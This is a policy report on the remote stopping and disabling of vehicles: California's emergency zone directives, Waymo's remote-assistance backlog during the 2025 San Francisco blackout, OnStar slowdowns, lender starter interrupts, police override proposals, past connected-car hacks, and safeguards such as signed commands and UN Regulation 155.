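The car starts to move after 107 seconds. If the captain had instead wanted to stop a car travelling at 30 mph, it would have covered 1.4 km in that time. The worker could order the stop first and check the caller and the cameras afterwards, which would cut the distance to about 830 m, but that is still much too far to protect someone lying in the road. A command through the operator is therefore best for cars that are already stationary and for dangers that are minutes away.

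A dishonest employee, or a thief with an employee's password, could skip the first five steps. California requires manufacturers to certify that their vehicles meet current industry standards for defending against "false vehicle control commands", but its DMV rules do not name the standards. An operator could also require a second employee to approve any command that reaches more than a few cars.

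### California's emergency line

California has made this arrangement compulsory through Assembly Bill 1777, passed in 2024, which added section 38751 to the state's Vehicle Code with effect from 1 July 2026. The section places the duties on the "manufacturer", which for a company such as Waymo is also the operator. According to Counsel Stack's *California § 38751*, a manufacturer whose vehicles run without a human operator on board must provide a free telephone line for emergency officials whenever one of those vehicles is on a public road. A remote worker with "situational awareness" of all the company's vehicles must answer calls to that line, or through the voice device in the car, within 30 seconds. Heavy commercial vehicles are exempt from the voice device requirement but still need the telephone line.

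The section sets no deadline for moving the car once the worker has answered, but it does require the worker to have the power to act. California DMV's *Express Terms*, a January 2026 draft of the state's rules on remote staff, also requires this. Remote assistants must be able to stop a vehicle in its current path and keep it there. During a traffic stop, they must obey the police and may not move the vehicle until an officer tells them to. Remote assistants in California would therefore be able to stop a vehicle, which the British definition of remote assistance excludes. The draft also requires each company to describe how it decides how many workers to have available, but sets no minimum.

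### What a zone directive requires

The same law lets any "emergency response official", including dispatchers, police officers and other first responders, clear a whole area by sending a zone directive. The directive identifies the place by address, intersection, coordinates or some other customary means. It must give an initial duration based on a reasonable assessment of the emergency, and the official may extend that duration. The emergency must be sudden and unexpected, and require immediate action to protect life, health, property or essential services.

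The manufacturer has two minutes from receiving the message to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. The limit applies only to sending that direction, and the cars may take much longer to leave. In its press release, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the California DMV wrote that companies must "direct their fleets to leave the identified areas within two minutes", which is easy to misread as a deadline for the cars to leave.

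In a zone one mile across, a car at the centre needs two minutes to reach the edge at an average of 15 mph, or six minutes in heavy traffic at 5 mph. If the operator uses the full two minutes it has to send the instruction, the car in heavy traffic leaves eight minutes after the message arrived. A car boxed in by fire engines may not leave at all. A car outside the zone can travel a mile at 30 mph in those first two minutes, so it might drive into the zone before the operator has to send anything.

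The statute sets out no method for an operator to verify a zone directive, but it does provide for a form of enrolment. Once an official gives notice of wanting to send such messages, the manufacturer has 30 business days, or about six weeks, to supply the necessary information. The two sides could use that period to set up passwords and exchange call-back numbers, which will be much harder if the agency waits until a wildfire to enrol.

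With those numbers on file, an operator can stop sending cars into the zone immediately, call the dispatch centre to check the directive, and order out the cars already inside once it is confirmed. If the directive proves false, the operator's cars will have avoided a few streets for a minute.

Some practical problems remain. The law does not specify how far cars must stay from an intersection. An official has to send the message to each manufacturer, so a city with four fleets needs four messages or a shared system that relays them. Officials can use the message only to make cars leave or avoid the area, but on a road full of people fleeing a fire, it might be better for an empty car to park in a side street and stay there.

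### Objections to the draft, and penalties

The first draft of the regulations was stricter. It defined an "avoidance area" as a place where automated vehicles could not operate until the agency that sent the message allowed travel to resume. Stakeholders objected that this went beyond the statute, and the California DMV agreed, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*. The adopted regulations define an avoidance area as one that the manufacturer must direct its fleet to leave or avoid for the stated period. The DMV also removed a reference to "any risk to public safety" from its definition of an emergency to match the statute.

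As a result, the manufacturer now has to give an order, whereas the draft would have banned its cars from the area outright. The zone also expires automatically unless someone extends it. This protects the public if an official forgets about a zone or abuses the power, but a busy incident commander has to remember to extend a zone that is still needed. The department does not name the objectors on this point. According to California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, manufacturers and local transport agencies both attended its June 2025 hearing. The change mainly suits the manufacturers.

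The press release still describes a rule close to the one in the abandoned draft, under which automated vehicles "are not permitted to enter this area for the duration of the incident". A fire chief who relies on that sentence will expect more than the regulations require.

If a company breaks the rules, the department can impose non-monetary penalties. It can reduce the company's fleet, operating area or hours, or require a person on board. It can also suspend or revoke the company's permit, normally after 30 days' notice, but immediately if it finds an imminent hazard.

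The statute also includes a limited sanction. The department cannot renew or reinstate a permit, or let a company expand its operational design domain, unless the company certifies that it complies with the rules on the telephone line, the voice device and the override. The certification does not cover zone directives, which are in a later subdivision. Commercial deployment permits do not expire, so the threat of non-renewal affects only testing permits.

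### The first three months

No public report yet describes an emergency geofencing message in use. The first serious disruption came three days after the law took effect, when about a dozen Waymo cars got stuck after the Fourth of July fireworks near the Golden Gate Bridge. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* attributes this to traffic, crowds and unexpected road closures. Some of the cars were stuck so long that their batteries ran out. According to CBS News' *San Francisco cracks down on where robotaxis can go during Fleet Week*, city officials said tow trucks took hours to reach them through the same congestion, which also stopped shuttle buses.

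A zone directive would have done little for cars that could not get out. Keeping them away beforehand would have worked better, but the emergency power does not cover a fireworks display, which is neither sudden nor unexpected. Later that month, Mayor Daniel Lurie asked the state for standards covering major events as well as emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). Bay Area congressman Kevin Mullin has introduced a bill that would set national standards for keeping automated vehicles out of the way of emergency work, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026).

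For Fleet Week in October, San Francisco decided in advance to close the northern waterfront to robotaxis from 10 a.m. to 6 p.m., Friday through Sunday. Ordinary taxis and ride-hailing cars may still enter. KQED's *Thinking of Taking Waymo to Fleet Week?* reports that officials based the limits on "lessons learned" from July. A planned closure gives an operator days to change its maps and warn its customers, so it does not test whether a dispatcher could close the same streets in two minutes.

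### Germany and Britain

Germany's Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021, requires driverless vehicles to have a human "technical supervisor". The supervisor can deactivate a vehicle at any time, and the vehicle then brings itself to a minimal risk condition. If the ADS cannot continue a trip unaided, it proposes a manoeuvre and sends the supervisor the data needed to decide whether to approve it. If the supervisor orders a manoeuvre that would endanger someone, the vehicle must not carry it out and must seek a minimal risk condition instead. German law therefore requires the final step in the table, in which the ADS checks its own path.

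German law also requires a vehicle to seek a minimal risk condition if it loses its radio link to the supervisor. This is sensible for one car with a broken aerial, but if a mobile network fails across a city, the rule stops every driverless car there at about the same moment. California instead requires a redundant communications network and a description of what the vehicle can do if the link fails. This lets the company have its cars drive on to a better stopping place, but relies on the company's judgment.

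Britain's rules are less settled. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for licensed operators of journeys without a "user in charge" (a person on board who could take over). The operator has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during a journey. The Act leaves most of the practical detail to regulations, and the government has aimed to have the full scheme in force in the second half of 2027. So British officials can still add a time limit for answering or a zone directive, and avoid California's confusion about what the two minutes cover.

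### The San Francisco power cut

All these arrangements assume that somebody is free to handle the request. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation blacked out about a third of San Francisco and its traffic lights. Waymo had more than 800 vehicles in the Bay Area at the time, according to Jacobs in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*.

Three days later, Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The company reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage. So many cars asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and the delayed answers added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them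 back to its depots in waves.

The account doesn't give the number of requests, the number of workers or the length of the wait. *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, from the Ukrainian technology site GSMinfo, gives other figures second-hand, from city documents reviewed by the magazine Fast Company. Waymo cars stopped for two minutes or longer almost 1,600 times that day, and people had to move about 60 of them by hand. One car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and another held up the fire crew on its way to the burning substation.

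If these figures are right, there was one long stop for every four or five dark signals crossed, though some stops may have had other causes. The 7,000 successful crossings are therefore poor evidence that the system coped.

A queue of this kind can form suddenly. Suppose a fleet has 800 cars and each request for help takes a worker one minute. On a normal day, when each car might ask once in five hours, five workers could manage the whole fleet. If each car starts asking after every ten minutes of driving, 40 workers can answer only 40 requests a minute, so each car gets an answer once every 20 minutes. It spends ten of those minutes driving, one getting help and nine waiting. At any moment, about 360 cars are standing in the road in the queue. These numbers are invented, and real requests would arrive less evenly.

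In this example, either doubling the number of workers or halving the number of requests would remove most of the wait. Waymo chose to reduce the requests. It attributed its confirmation rules to caution during its early deployment, and began giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This should help in the next power cut, but it may not help after an earthquake, when the cars would request help with different problems.

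The operator could also have parked cars sooner. Forty workers can support 440 cars without a queue, since each car needs one minute of help in every 11. If the operator parks the other 360 as soon as the queue starts to grow, the same number of cars keep moving, but the rest wait at the kerb instead of in the junctions. Fortune (2025) reports that Philip Koopman called the episode an "operational management failure" and did not think the cars' software had failed. The arithmetic partly supports him, since a manager watching the queue could have acted before stopped cars filled the streets. But the software had generated the requests for help, so the two causes are hard to separate.

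Some of the cars also blocked one another. Smith points out that clearing such a jam may mean moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote assistance staff handle each car separately. A worker who answers the oldest request first may try to move a car that others still block. The operator needs someone who can see the whole jam on a map and decide which cars to move first.

### When officials cannot get through

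The city also had trouble reaching Waymo. Officials told CBS News that their attempts failed until the mayor personally called the company. Waymo's December explanation did not mention these problems, but at a hearing in March its project manager, Sam Cooper, acknowledged "the difficulty the Department of Emergency Management and other agencies experienced in reaching us". According to GSMinfo's summary, dispatchers called Waymo 31 times and spent nearly three hours on the line, on a day when emergency calls rose by 40%.

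That is an average of almost six minutes a call. Had the 30-second rule been in force, it would have shortened only the wait for an answer. The dispatcher would still have been on the phone while the worker tried to free the car. An operator could save dispatchers much of that time by giving them a live map of its stopped vehicles.

Governor Gavin Newsom has signed Senate Bill 1246, which will require part of this in California from 1 July 2028. Companies will have to tell local authorities the location and state of their vehicles during a system-wide failure. According to Engadget's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*, the law also requires "local incident technicians" who can help at the scene and introduces local penalties for a vehicle that blocks responders for more than 30 minutes in an emergency.

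The 30-minute threshold is generous. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, estimates that such delays take about 20 minutes on average to resolve, according to GSMinfo. The typical blockage would therefore bring no penalty, although 20 minutes is far too long for a patient in cardiac arrest. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Cummings has also argued for regulating how operators use remote assistance. A rule on how fast operators must respond to their cars' requests for help during a surge would address the cause of the blockages more directly.

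The telephone line and the data link can also fail together. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic lights, and warns that an earthquake, flood or fire could leave hundreds of robotaxis frozen. Neither Axios nor Waymo says how many cars lost their connection. The car therefore needs a default response that works without outside help. After perhaps 30 seconds without an answer, it could leave the junction if its own sensors show a safe path, then park at the first suitable place.

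Another standstill occurred in Wuhan, China, on the evening of 31 March 2026, when more than 100 robotaxis run by the internet company Baidu stopped, some in the middle lane of an elevated ring road. Police blamed a "system malfunction" and reported no injuries, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). A message on one passenger's screen said staff would arrive within five minutes. Nobody came, so the passenger pressed an SOS button, heard that staff were on their way, and finally opened the door and got out.

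The police did not explain the malfunction, so it is unclear whether the fault lay in the cars, the network or Baidu's central system. Whatever the cause, passengers in the middle lane had to get help through the company whose service had just failed. They could open the doors without the company, but some were afraid to get out with traffic passing on both sides.

### Stopping a whole city

The link an operator uses to clear vehicles from three blocks around a fire could also be used to keep an entire population at home. In *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, Goodall (2024) considers a future in which automated vehicles do most of the driving and many have no steering wheel. A government could then restrict travel by making arrangements with a few vehicle or map companies. It might also manage without their help, for example by jamming the vehicles' wireless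 links.

The paper argues from a historical case and includes one calculation but no simulation. During the search for the Boston Marathon bomber in April 2013, the governor asked residents to stay indoors. Compliance was voluntary, but the streets were nearly empty. The lockdown involved 19,000 National Guard troops and cost an estimated $250 million to $330 million. Goodall argues that such expense has kept lockdowns rare, and worries that automated vehicles would make them cheap.

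Goodall calculates whether remote workers could rescue people whose cars had stopped responding to them. He assumes that automated vehicles do all American driving, that each needs help once every 397 hours, and that each request takes five minutes. A standard formula for staffing call centres gives 19,072 workers for the whole country. But about 147,000 vehicles are on the road in the Boston area at any moment, so if all of them needed a remote driver at once, there would be almost eight vehicles for every worker in the United States.

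The real shortage would be worse, because the 19,072 staff work in shifts. Under the same assumptions, only about 2,500 requests would be in progress across the country at an average moment, so most of the staff would be off duty or waiting for busier hours. The figure of 397 hours is a weak basis for these estimates, because it is the rate at which Waymo's test cars in California disengaged in 2018, and a disengagement is not the same as a request for help. The conclusion would hold even if that figure were far off, since no company would pay for one remote driver per car.

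Goodall proposes that officials use the least restrictive measure that works, over the smallest area and for the shortest time, with exceptions for medical emergencies, caring duties and essential work. He would leave decisions about a whole city to political leaders and have the powers lapse unless someone renews them.

California's law meets the last of these conditions because each zone directive has a duration, but the law sets no maximum area or time and makes no exception for a car taking someone to hospital. Any police officer may send a directive, whether it covers one junction or a whole city. Massachusetts, by contrast, lets mayors and city managers impose a curfew during civil disorder, but only after two hours' notice.

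Two hours would be useless in a fire, so the safeguards should depend on the size of the zone. A single officer could close a few blocks for an hour. Closing a whole district might need approval from the head of the emergency management office, and a city-wide order might need the mayor's approval and a public record of who gave the order and why. The operator can enforce these limits in software by rejecting any message that exceeds the sender's authority and calling the dispatch centre at once. A car with a passenger who needs a hospital should be able to leave or cross the zone by a route the dispatcher confirms is clear.

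## Direct remote disabling by police or owners

An operator can reject a zone directive that exceeds the sender's authority, but a privately owned car has no operator. Carmakers, lenders and police forces have looked for ways to disable such cars remotely. The systems differ most in how many people must agree before a car loses power.

### Stopping a stolen car

Since its 2009 models, General Motors has offered a slowdown service for stolen cars through OnStar, its connected-car service. According to PursuitResponse, a website that promotes technology for ending police chases, the owner reports the theft to the police and then calls OnStar, where an adviser locates the car by satellite and tells the police where it is. On some models the adviser also sends an ignition block, which keeps the engine from starting the next time someone tries.

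When officers have the car in clear sight, the OnStar adviser flashes the car's exterior lights so they can confirm they are following the right one. Once the officers decide that conditions are suitable, the adviser reduces engine power while the steering and brakes keep working. After an arrest, OnStar can re-enable the car if the police ask.

Neither the owner nor an officer can stop the car alone. According to GM's *About OnStar Stolen Vehicle Assistance*, the owner must file a police report first, and OnStar gives the car's location only to the police. This makes it harder for someone to use a false theft report to find a partner who has left in the family car. The flashing lights add a check that the command is going to the right car, which matters as much as checking who sent it when several similar cars are on the road.

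A car that loses power takes a long time to stop. If it slows by 0.5 m/s² on average, a plausible figure for a coasting car, it needs about 58 seconds and 840 m to stop from 65 mph, compared with 7.3 seconds and 106 m for a controlled stop. The service therefore suits a chase on an open road but can't protect someone just ahead of the car.

OnStar remotely stopped a carjacked Chevrolet Tahoe in Visalia, California, in October 2009, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OnStar stops truck that was carjacked at gunpoint* (2009). A man with a sawn-off shotgun took the truck from its owner, who persuaded his passenger to obey because he knew that OnStar could disable it. When police spotted the truck, the gunman sped away, and OnStar brought it to a halt. He then ran.

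Such stops were rare, at five to seven a month according to GM's figure in *OnStar Celebrates Five Years of Stolen Vehicle Slowdowns* (2013). By then, OnStar had helped find more than 59,000 stolen vehicles in 17 years, or about 290 a month, so it helped locate cars far more often than it slowed them. GM's figures do not show how often a slowdown failed or led to a crash.

### Starter interrupts

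Some lenders use a cruder device, the starter interrupt, which keeps a car from starting after the borrower misses a payment. The New York Times reported in 2014 that about two million American cars had one, mostly cars bought by people with poor credit. The lender alone decides whether to disable the car, and it benefits from doing so because a borrower who cannot get to work has a strong reason to pay.

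One mother told the newspaper that she could not drive her feverish daughter to hospital because the lender had disabled her car. Another borrower said hers had shut down on a motorway. Manufacturers say the devices act only on the starter and cannot stop a running engine, but even if that is true, a car that stalls at a junction may not restart.

Cars are sometimes disabled by mistake, without any attack. In 2023 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sued the loan servicer USASF, alleging that it had wrongly disabled cars at least 7,500 times. California requires dealers who lend to their own customers to warn buyers before disabling a car, and to let them start it in an emergency for 24 hours afterwards. A police or carmaker system could include the same emergency start for owners whose cars it disables by mistake.

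### A remote override for automated cars

An automated car can stop without losing power, because its software can choose a place to stop. *Remote interrogation and override for automated driving system* (Green, 2017), a patent assigned to General Motors, describes how a police officer, ambulance crew or manufacturer's representative could use this ability.

The officer carries a device, or has one in the patrol car, that communicates with nearby vehicles by short-range radio. The device first sends a car an identification request, preferably with an authorisation code. The car replies that its ADS is in control and gives the ADS model. If the officer then presses a button, the car performs a minimal-risk manoeuvre, which may be a stop in path or a pull-over, depending on the car's location and the traffic. A second input cancels the request, and the car may resume its trip.

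This is better than cutting the power because the car keeps its brakes, steering and sensors throughout. Short-range radio also limits the officer's reach to nearby cars. But the authorisation code is only a preferred feature, and the patent's broadest claim covers a car that carries out a command without checking for a code. The patent also does not show that GM built the system.

Green has the device report each override to a server, which counts overrides by ADS model. When a model's count passes a threshold, the server sends every such device a command to stop any car of that model it detects. Those cars may stay disabled until someone repairs them.

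The threshold should use the rate of stops per car rather than the total. Suppose police stop one automated car in 10,000 each month for reasons unrelated to its software, such as a suspect on board. A model with 500,000 cars on the road would reach a threshold of 100 stops in two months, but one with 5,000 cars would take almost 17 years. The server would disable the most popular model first, even if it were the safest. A person should investigate before any count can disable a whole model.

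In the other extension, an emergency vehicle with its siren on sends the override to every automated car in range, and the server does not log these requests. Cars that stop in their lanes could block the emergency vehicle instead of letting it through. Without a log, there would also be no record if its driver used the siren when there was no emergency.

### The European plan for built-in remote stopping

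The European Network of Law Enforcement Technology Services (ENLETS), a group of police technology specialists that reports to a working party of the EU Council, proposed a technological standard for remote stopping that could be a "build in standard" for all cars entering the European market, automated or not. The proposal was part of its work programme for 2014 to 2020, according to *New police cooperation plan includes surveillance, intelligence-gathering and remote vehicle stopping technology* (2014) by the civil liberties organisation Statewatch.

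Under the leaked plan, as ITS International described it, an officer at a control-room computer would cut a suspect car's fuel supply and switch off its ignition. The aim was to end dangerous chases and replace tyre spikes, and the device could have been in all new cars by the end of the decade. The officer might not see the road, whereas OnStar waits until officers have the car in sight.

The Council's committee on internal security endorsed the work programme in December 2013, but added that no country had to take part or pay. Statewatch's *Police push ahead with remote vehicle stopping technology despite "Big Brother" concerns* reports that Britain led the remote-stopping work. In *System for stopping cars remotely*, a question in the European Parliament, van der Kammen (2014) asked the European Commission whether it was involved and whether the plan had any link to eCall, the system that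 calls the emergency services after a crash.

In a survey by the insurance comparison site Comparethemarket.com, reported in Statewatch's *Motorists say no to remote stopping in cars*, 47% of motorists thought remote stopping would lead to a "Big Brother state", 46% feared that police could abuse it, and 29% thought it could cause more accidents than it prevented. The survey's wording and sample may have influenced these figures, so they are better evidence that the objections were common than of exactly how common they were.

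The Commission gave ENLETS €500,000 for its work in 2015, according to Statewatch's *EU funding for network developing surveillance, intelligence-gathering and remote vehicle stopping tools*. The money supported the network as a whole. By the end of the decade, the EU had not required new cars to have a remote-stop device.

### What direct police access could prevent

The plan's supporters were concerned about the danger of police chases. The Bureau of Justice Statistics (2017), part of the US Department of Justice, estimates that American police conducted 68,000 vehicle pursuits in 2012, and that 351 people died in related crashes. Of those killed between 1996 and 2015, 29% were in vehicles not involved in the chase and another 4% were bystanders.

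More recent figures are worse. *Police Pursuit Fatalities in the US, 2009 to 2023* (Hendrix, Martin and colleagues, 2026) counted 6,352 deaths in 5,425 fatal pursuit crashes, an average of 423 deaths a year. Adjusted for population and the number of crashes, deaths rose by 2% a year. The paper also cites estimates that about 40% of pursuits end in a crash and 20% in injury. If the 20% estimate held for all 68,000 pursuits, about 13,600 a year would injure someone.

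Federal data on fatal police pursuits miss some deaths. Reporters at the San Francisco Chronicle found 662 pursuit deaths from 2017 to 2021 that were missing from the published data. NHTSA told them that it excludes some cases, such as those in which an officer rams a vehicle on purpose.

These figures measure the harm from chases, but not how much of it a remote stop would prevent. If one fleeing car in ten had the device and it ended four in five of their chases before anyone died, it would save about 34 of the 423 lives lost each year. This estimate assumes deaths are spread evenly across old and new cars. Some people would still die before an officer could identify the car and send the command, and a driver who has lost power can still steer into a pedestrian.

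Automated driving weakens the argument, because an ADS does not flee from the police. A suspect who wants to escape has to switch it off and drive by hand. A command for the ADS to pull over then does nothing unless it can also override a human driver. To end chases, police therefore need power over manual driving as well, which is a much broader power than the ability to stop automated cars.

Police can also limit pursuits or track fleeing cars, neither of which requires access to the car's controls. In 2012, agencies that left the decision to officers conducted 17 pursuits per 100 officers, compared with 8 at agencies with restrictive policies and 2 at those that discouraged or banned pursuits, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics. The agencies differ in other ways, so their policies cannot explain the whole gap. Hendrix and colleagues also cite field trials in which police attached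 satellite trackers to fleeing cars and caught 80% of suspects, with no injuries or damage. Officers may have chosen easier chases for those trials, but trackers have the great advantage that they cannot stop the wrong car in moving traffic.

Direct access would save time in other emergencies. The fire captain's request to an operator took 107 seconds, 85 of which were spent reaching a worker and proving who was calling. An officer with a direct link could avoid most of that delay. Direct access would help most when a car is about to become a danger and nobody at the company answers.

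The case for remote disabling is hardest to dismiss when a vehicle is used as a weapon. In Nice in 2016, a man drove a lorry through a crowd and killed 86 people within minutes. A command that stopped the lorry early would have saved many of them, but the police would have had to identify and reach it in that time. An attacker who planned to use an automated car would first have to defeat its collision avoidance, and might disable the remote stop as well. *The Police Could Be Controlling Your Self-Driving Car* (RAND, 2016), by the management scientist Martin Libicki, lists such tampering among the problems that any override system would have to solve.

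### Stops without suspicion

Under the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, a traffic stop is a seizure, so officers normally need a reason to suspect an offence. Joh's *Automated Seizures* considers what happens to the law when the police can stop cars remotely and automatically. She points out that traffic stops are the most common contact American adults have with the police, so changing how stops work would affect many people.

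The Fourth Amendment's existing rules on stops would probably still apply to remote disabling. The Supreme Court treats a stop as a seizure when the government intentionally ends someone's movement, whatever means it uses. In 1979 the Court barred officers from stopping cars at random to check licences, and in 2000 it rejected checkpoints meant for general crime control, although it had earlier allowed checkpoints for drunk drivers. *When Autonomous Vehicles Take over the Road* (2021) concludes that police will still be able to stop automated vehicles under the Fourth Amendment. On that reading, an officer needs the same grounds to disable a vehicle remotely as to pull it over.

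But automated cars could create pressure to weaken those grounds. A car that keeps to the speed limit and signals every turn gives an officer few lawful reasons to stop it. Pearl (2022) argues that criminals could use fully automated cars with an extremely low risk of detection. One of her six possible solutions is to require users of these cars to give implied consent to stops without suspicion. If lawmakers adopted that solution and also gave police a remote stop, officers would need neither a reason nor much time to stop a car, and the two main limits on traffic stops would disappear.

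Officers' time currently limits how many vehicles police can stop. An officer who spends 15 minutes on each traffic stop can make four an hour, but one who sends remote commands that take ten seconds each could make 360. Goodall's worry that lockdowns would become common if they were easy also applies to individual stops.

Automation would also lead to more wrongful stops. Suppose cameras in a city read a million number plates a day and wrongly match one in 10,000 to a wanted vehicle. A system that acted on every match would wrongly stop 100 vehicles a day. An officer who sees the alert first can notice, for example, that the wanted vehicle is a red van and the one on the road is a blue saloon.

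Supporters could reply that remote stops remove some of the danger and bias of ordinary policing, because nobody has to walk up to a car window on a dark road and a computer can record every stop and the reason for it. This reply is persuasive only if officers must give a reason before sending the command and someone outside the police can read the record. Otherwise, a driver whose car slows down and then returns to normal may never learn that an officer caused it.

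The number of people with access is a separate problem. RAND's commentary estimates that equipping every American police officer would create hundreds of thousands of authorised users, and more if soldiers, fire crews and bus drivers also had access. With 500,000 users, a theft or misuse rate of one credential in 10,000 a year would mean 50 stolen or misused credentials annually. A stolen credential could also be used from another country, whereas impersonating an officer at the roadside affects only one street.

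Libicki argues that commands would have to be standardised across all automated cars, and that police would need a way to address one car without affecting others nearby. Standard commands would spare officers from learning a different system for each make, but a single flaw in the standard could expose every make.

An earlier RAND report for the National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Department of Justice, described a possible future in which officers direct unoccupied cars to move. Techdirt's *Should Police Have The Right To Take Control Of Self-Driving Cars?* criticises the report for offering few solutions to the risks it acknowledges, and warns that police access would give hackers new targets. However, in one scene Techdirt quotes, an officer stops a car with a gesture, which requires no remote access. Slashdot's *When Should Cops Be Allowed To Take Control of Self-Driving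 Cars?* quotes the report's warning that abuses could follow without tight controls.

Connected cars already accept remote commands, as OnStar's have for years, so police access may add somewhat less risk than Techdirt suggests. But it would greatly increase both the number of users and the range of makes. Police can avoid holding credentials for all these cars by sending requests through the carmaker, as they do with an operator's fleet. The delay is a drawback, but mostly in emergencies in which a remote stop has doubtful value anyway.

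### How people have gained access

The first well-known misuse happened in 2010 and took no sophisticated attack. A car dealership in Austin, Texas, had laid off an employee and closed his account on its starter-interrupt system. Police said he got back in through a colleague's account and worked through a list of about 1,100 customers. More than 100 of them found that their cars would not start or that their horns kept honking. This ended after about five days, when the dealership reset its employees' passwords. The Open Rights Group's *Vehicle kill switch* page lists Wired's report of the case alongside the European police plan.

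In July 2015, a demonstration by the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek alarmed carmakers. They took remote control of functions in a Jeep Cherokee while Andy Greenberg, a journalist for Wired, drove it on a motorway near St Louis. Greenberg had agreed to the test but did not know what they would do. They cut the Jeep's acceleration on a stretch with no hard shoulder, and it slowed to a crawl with a lorry coming up behind. They could also disable the brakes at low speeds.

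Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles within days and sent owners a software update on a USB stick. The mobile network also blocked the researchers' route into the cars, which protected owners who never installed the update.

More recent findings mostly concern flaws in websites that customers, dealers or employees use to manage cars. Researchers reported these flaws to the companies, which fixed them before publication. The table includes Spireon, which tracks vehicles for fleets and lenders.

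| Case | Access gained | Vehicles exposed | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin dealership, 2010 | Starter block and horn | About 1,100, of which more than 100 affected | Dealership reset staff passwords |
| Jeep, 2015 | Acceleration, and brakes at low speed | 1.4 million recalled | Network block and software update |
| Spireon, published 2023 | Location, unlocking and starter block, including for police cars and ambulances | About 15.5 million, by the researchers' estimate | Company closed the flaws |
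| Kia, 2024 | Location, locks, horn and remote start | Millions | Kia repaired its website about two months after the report |
| Subaru, published 2025 | Location history, locks, remote start and stop | Connected cars in the US, Canada and Japan | Subaru closed the flaw within a day |
| Dealer website of an unnamed carmaker, 2025 | Customer data and unlocking | Not published; more than 1,000 US dealers used the site | Carmaker closed the flaws in about a week |

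The researchers who examined the websites did not report control over the brakes or steering of a moving car. But the Spireon case is the most worrying for remote stopping, because anyone who found the same flaws could have kept part of a city's emergency fleet from starting. These cases show that the company's accounts and servers need as much protection as the car. They cannot show how often misuse occurs, because there is no comparable count of criminals who found such flaws first and kept quiet.

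### Safeguards that follow from the cases

Every command should carry a digital signature, which the sender's system computes from the command and a secret key. The car uses the matching public key to confirm who signed the command and that nobody has altered it. The signed text should name one vehicle and include a serial number and an expiry time, so that nobody can redirect the command to another car or reuse an old one.

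The expiry time also protects against delayed commands. An officer may order a slowdown while the car is on a straight road, but a weak signal could delay the command until the car is on a level crossing. If the limit were ten seconds, a car at 65 mph could travel at most 290 m before the command lapsed. An ignition block for a parked car could remain valid for much longer.

Signing commands would not have prevented the Austin case, because the former employee used the dealership's own system, which would have signed his commands. Requiring two people to authorise each command would have made it harder, since he would have needed a second account. OnStar's arrangement is stronger than two logins at the same company, because the police and the carmaker each have to agree. For an urgent but low-risk command, such as an ignition block on a car reported stolen, one person could act first and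 a second could review it within the hour.

Limiting how many vehicles can be disabled, and how quickly, reduces the damage when the other checks fail. If the dealership's system had allowed only three blocks a day, the former employee could have disabled about 15 cars in five days instead of more than 100. A carmaker that carries out six slowdowns a month could set a national limit of ten a day without delaying any genuine request. The limit should be enforced by a separate system that the people sending commands cannot change. A fleet-wide stop for a software fault would need its own procedure, with more senior approval.

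The Jeep test shows why no remote command should cut the power at speed. An automated car should receive a request for a minimal-risk manoeuvre, as in Green's patent, and keep its collision avoidance active. In a car with a human driver, power should fall gradually while the steering, brakes and lights keep working. This should happen only while an officer can see the road around the car. The car itself should reject commands for anything more abrupt, so that even a thief with a valid credential cannot trigger it.

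Occupants need to know what is happening. GM considered having a recorded voice tell a thief that the car was about to stop, according to a news report quoted in Schneier's *OnStar to Stop Cars Remotely*. Schneier, a security writer, doubts that the remote-stopping service is a good idea. Most occupants of an automated car will be innocent, so the car should announce that it is stopping on an official order, name the agency and open a line to someone who can answer questions. An exception for kidnappings may be necessary, but an officer should have to request it and explain why.

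The system should log who approved each command and why, where the car stopped and when it was released. The police and the carmaker have reasons to hide embarrassing mistakes, so an outside body should be able to read the log and publish yearly totals. Owners should be told of any stop, even if an investigation delays the notice.

The car also needs a rule for when it loses contact with the command system. In late 2025, Russian media reported that hundreds of Porsches in Russia would not start, and a large dealer group blamed a lost connection to their satellite alarm system. The cause remains disputed, but the case illustrates the danger of treating a lost connection as a command to disable the car. A car that has received no such command should keep working. If contact fails during a stop, the car should complete the stop and stay still until someone releases it on the spot. A thief could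 then avoid a remote stop by jamming the signal before the command arrives, but that is preferable to a network failure that strands thousands of owners.

### What UN Regulation 155 requires

UN Regulation 155, in force since January 2021, makes cybersecurity a condition of vehicle approval in the countries that apply it. The European Union has required all new vehicles to comply since July 2024. A manufacturer must first obtain a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, the procedures it uses to find and handle risks throughout a vehicle's life, including risks from suppliers. The certificate lasts up to three years.

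The manufacturer must then show, for each vehicle type, that it has assessed the risks, protected the vehicle against them and tested the protections. An annex lists threats to consider, including false messages to the vehicle and staff who abuse their access to the company's servers. The corresponding measures include checking that messages are authentic, controlling staff access and planning for server failures. The manufacturer must also monitor for attacks, respond within a reasonable time, be able to investigate them and report to the approval authority at least once a year.

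These duties cover much of what went wrong with the Jeep and the carmakers' websites. They would do less for the drivers in Austin, because they apply to the manufacturer seeking approval and not to a lender or dealer that adds a starter interrupt after the sale. The United States does not apply the Regulation, and its own cybersecurity guidance for carmakers is voluntary.

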